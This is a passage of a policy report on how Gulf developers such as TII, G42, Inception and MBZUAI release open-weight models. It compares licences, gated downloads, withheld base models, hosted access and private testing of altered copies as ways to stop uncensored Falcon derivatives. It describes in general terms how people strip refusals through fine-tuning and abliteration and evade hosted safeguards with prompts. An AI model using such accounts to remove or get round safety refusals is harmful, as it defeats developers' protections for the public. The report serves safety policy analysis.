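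In the online summary of its framework, G42 mentions open release only at the first security level, for models with "no significant security risks". At the second, G42 aims to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or group could obtain the weights, a goal it could hardly meet after publishing them. The second level of safeguards includes monitoring use in real time and filtering prompts, which G42 can't do when a model runs on someone else's computer. The framework therefore seems to rule out open weights above the first level, although the summary doesn't explicitly ban them.

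This is a sensible rule for severe risks, but it would probably not affect the models people have uncensored so far. Sexual role-play, harassment and ordinary fraud fall outside both thresholds. It is also unclear how G42 applied the framework to Jais 2, which its subsidiary Inception released in December 2025. The announcement describes a "comprehensive safety-first framework" of training, evaluation and user feedback, but gives no security level for the model.

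Other companies' policies are not a demanding standard either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the policies of 12 developers. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every other company would score 54%.

### Would a different release have stopped the uncensored Falcons?

The table applies seven release choices to the known cases. The answers are inferences from how each maker worked, because TII never tried most of the alternatives.

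| Choice | Hartford's two Falcons (2023) | The five edited Falcon 3 models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | None for users |
| Licence with limits on use | Allowed | Allowed | Not open source |
| Licence that forbids removing safeguards | Probably not covered | Forbidden, but hard to enforce | Legal risk for researchers and people who adapt the model |
| Gated download | Little effect | Little effect | Some users stay away |
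| Chat weights without base weights | Harder to make | No effect | A worse starting point for new models |
| Hosted access only | Prevented | Prevented | Nobody can run the model privately |
| Testing an altered copy first | No effect unless TII withheld the weights | No effect unless TII withheld the weights | Some time and money |

The Apache 2.0 licence makes a model easiest to adopt but gives its developer almost no control over what others do with it. Inception uses it for Jais, and MBZUAI presents it as good practice. Xing describes K2 Horizon, released under the same licence, as "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like".

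TII's newer licence would not have stopped any of the seven derivatives either. It mainly burdens businesses, which have to build products on Falcon knowing that TII can change the list of forbidden uses. TII evidently thinks the policy is worth that burden, since it has kept such a policy for every new model since Falcon 180B.

### Forbidding the removal of safeguards

A licence that forbade removing safeguards would have put huihui-ai and ChiKoi7 in breach as soon as they edited Falcon 3. TII could then have complained to Hugging Face about the alteration instead of looking for a missing notice. By then, though, other people might already have copied the models. The ban would probably not have covered Hartford's versions, because he started from base models.

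Such a ban could also apply to people it was not meant to stop. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a company that trained Falcon on its customer-service records might break the licence without knowing it. The KAUST researchers had to strip refusals from models to test their defence against abliteration. A careful licence could exempt research and accidental changes, but a hobbyist could then describe an uncensored model as research.

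TII, Inception and MBZUAI do not use such a licence. A developer could rely on it more to express disapproval of uncensored versions than to prevent them. It might still be worth having for a developer that wants clear grounds for requesting takedowns and is willing to give up the open-source label.

### Gates and missing base models

An ordinary access gate on Hugging Face would probably have made little difference. Hartford publishes under his own name, and huihui-ai has put a similar gate on one of its uncensored models.

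A stricter gate could check who people are and why they want the model. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that developers might eventually limit some advanced weights to verified users. This might have discouraged a pseudonymous uploader. But a single approved user can leak the files, and copies of Meta's first Llama model did spread beyond the researchers Meta had approved. A strict gate would also shut out many of the students and small companies that TII hopes will adopt Falcon. Since a 7B model has many rivals, they would probably download one of those instead.

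If TII had withheld the base models, Hartford would have had to start from the chat models and train out whatever refusals they had learned. That would have been more work, but probably not much more, because TII is not known to have trained them on any dedicated safety data. Withholding the base models would not have affected the people who edited the Falcon 3 chat models.

Withholding base models makes it harder for others to build something new from them. Inception could make its adapted Jais models only because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2. Yet Inception's Jais 2 collection had no base models in March 2026. If Inception withheld them for safety, it gave up some adoption for a modest benefit, but its reasons may have been commercial.

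MBZUAI has taken the opposite approach with K2 Horizon, promising to publish copies of the largest model from several stages of training, along with its data and training code. Some of those copies will presumably date from before the model was trained to refuse requests, so anyone could start from them. Outsiders will also be able to check the training data for dangerous material, which they can't do for Jais 2.

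### Keeping the weights private

Hosted access would have prevented all seven models, because TII would have kept the weights on its own servers. It could also have filtered requests, watched for misuse and closed accounts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in its report on open models that people also get around safeguards on hosted models, either with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning the models through the developer's service. But NTIA found that developers' countermeasures do not reliably work once the weights are public.

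Keeping Falcon private would not have prevented uncensored models in general, since Hartford and huihui-ai both made them from other developers' weights. It would have protected TII's name but done little to protect the public.

It would also have given up much of what Gulf developers say they want. Xing argues that progress depends on being able to examine and improve a technology, "not simply access it through an API". A foreign government that worries about relying on an American supplier would gain little by relying on an Emirati one instead. MBZUAI designed the smallest K2 Horizon model to run on devices such as watches, which is much less useful if every request has to go to a server.

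Hosted access makes more sense where a Gulf model has an ability that other open models lack. Falcon-Emirati might be one. TII plans to offer the model through its Falcon Chat service, where it could see whether people try to use it for scams, and block those who do, before deciding whether to publish the weights. Withholding the weights would do little harm, because Emiratis who just want to chat in their own dialect don't need them.

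### Testing an altered copy first

Developers can decide how openly to release each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that bases this decision on the model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. The Centre for Future Generations also wants stricter conditions for more capable models. Both proposals need evidence about what a model can do once someone removes its refusals, because a determined person would use that version.

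A developer can get that evidence by making an uncensored copy privately and testing it before release. For a Gulf model, the test should include Arabic and compare the copy with uncensored models that people can already download. If the Gulf model gives no more useful help than those models, the developer has a good reason to publish it. If it gives much more, the developer can limit access before the weights spread.

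OpenAI has tested a hostile fine-tune of its open gpt-oss model, so there is at least one precedent from a leading company. According to METR's comparison of company policies, G42 has committed to finding out the full capabilities of its models, although a model can be tested thoroughly without being altered.

Inception is well placed to do this. When G42 launched its framework, it also introduced a leaderboard that uses a set of Inception's safety tests to measure risks in cyber security, chemistry and biology. At the time, Andrew Jackson was both G42's chief responsible AI officer and Inception's chief executive. Inception could run those tests on an altered Jais at little extra cost, and add Arabic tests for fraud and propaganda.

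Testing would probably not have changed TII's decision to release Falcon 3 3B. The model has so little expert knowledge that TII could reasonably have released it even after seeing an altered copy answer most harmful requests. The same test would be much more informative for a model like K2 Horizon 375B, whose developer says it rivals the best open models.

A test can only affect a release if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. G42's security levels give it a basis for withholding weights, at least for biological and cyber risks. TII had published no equivalent when METR last counted, so an outsider could not tell what result would make it keep a Falcon model private.
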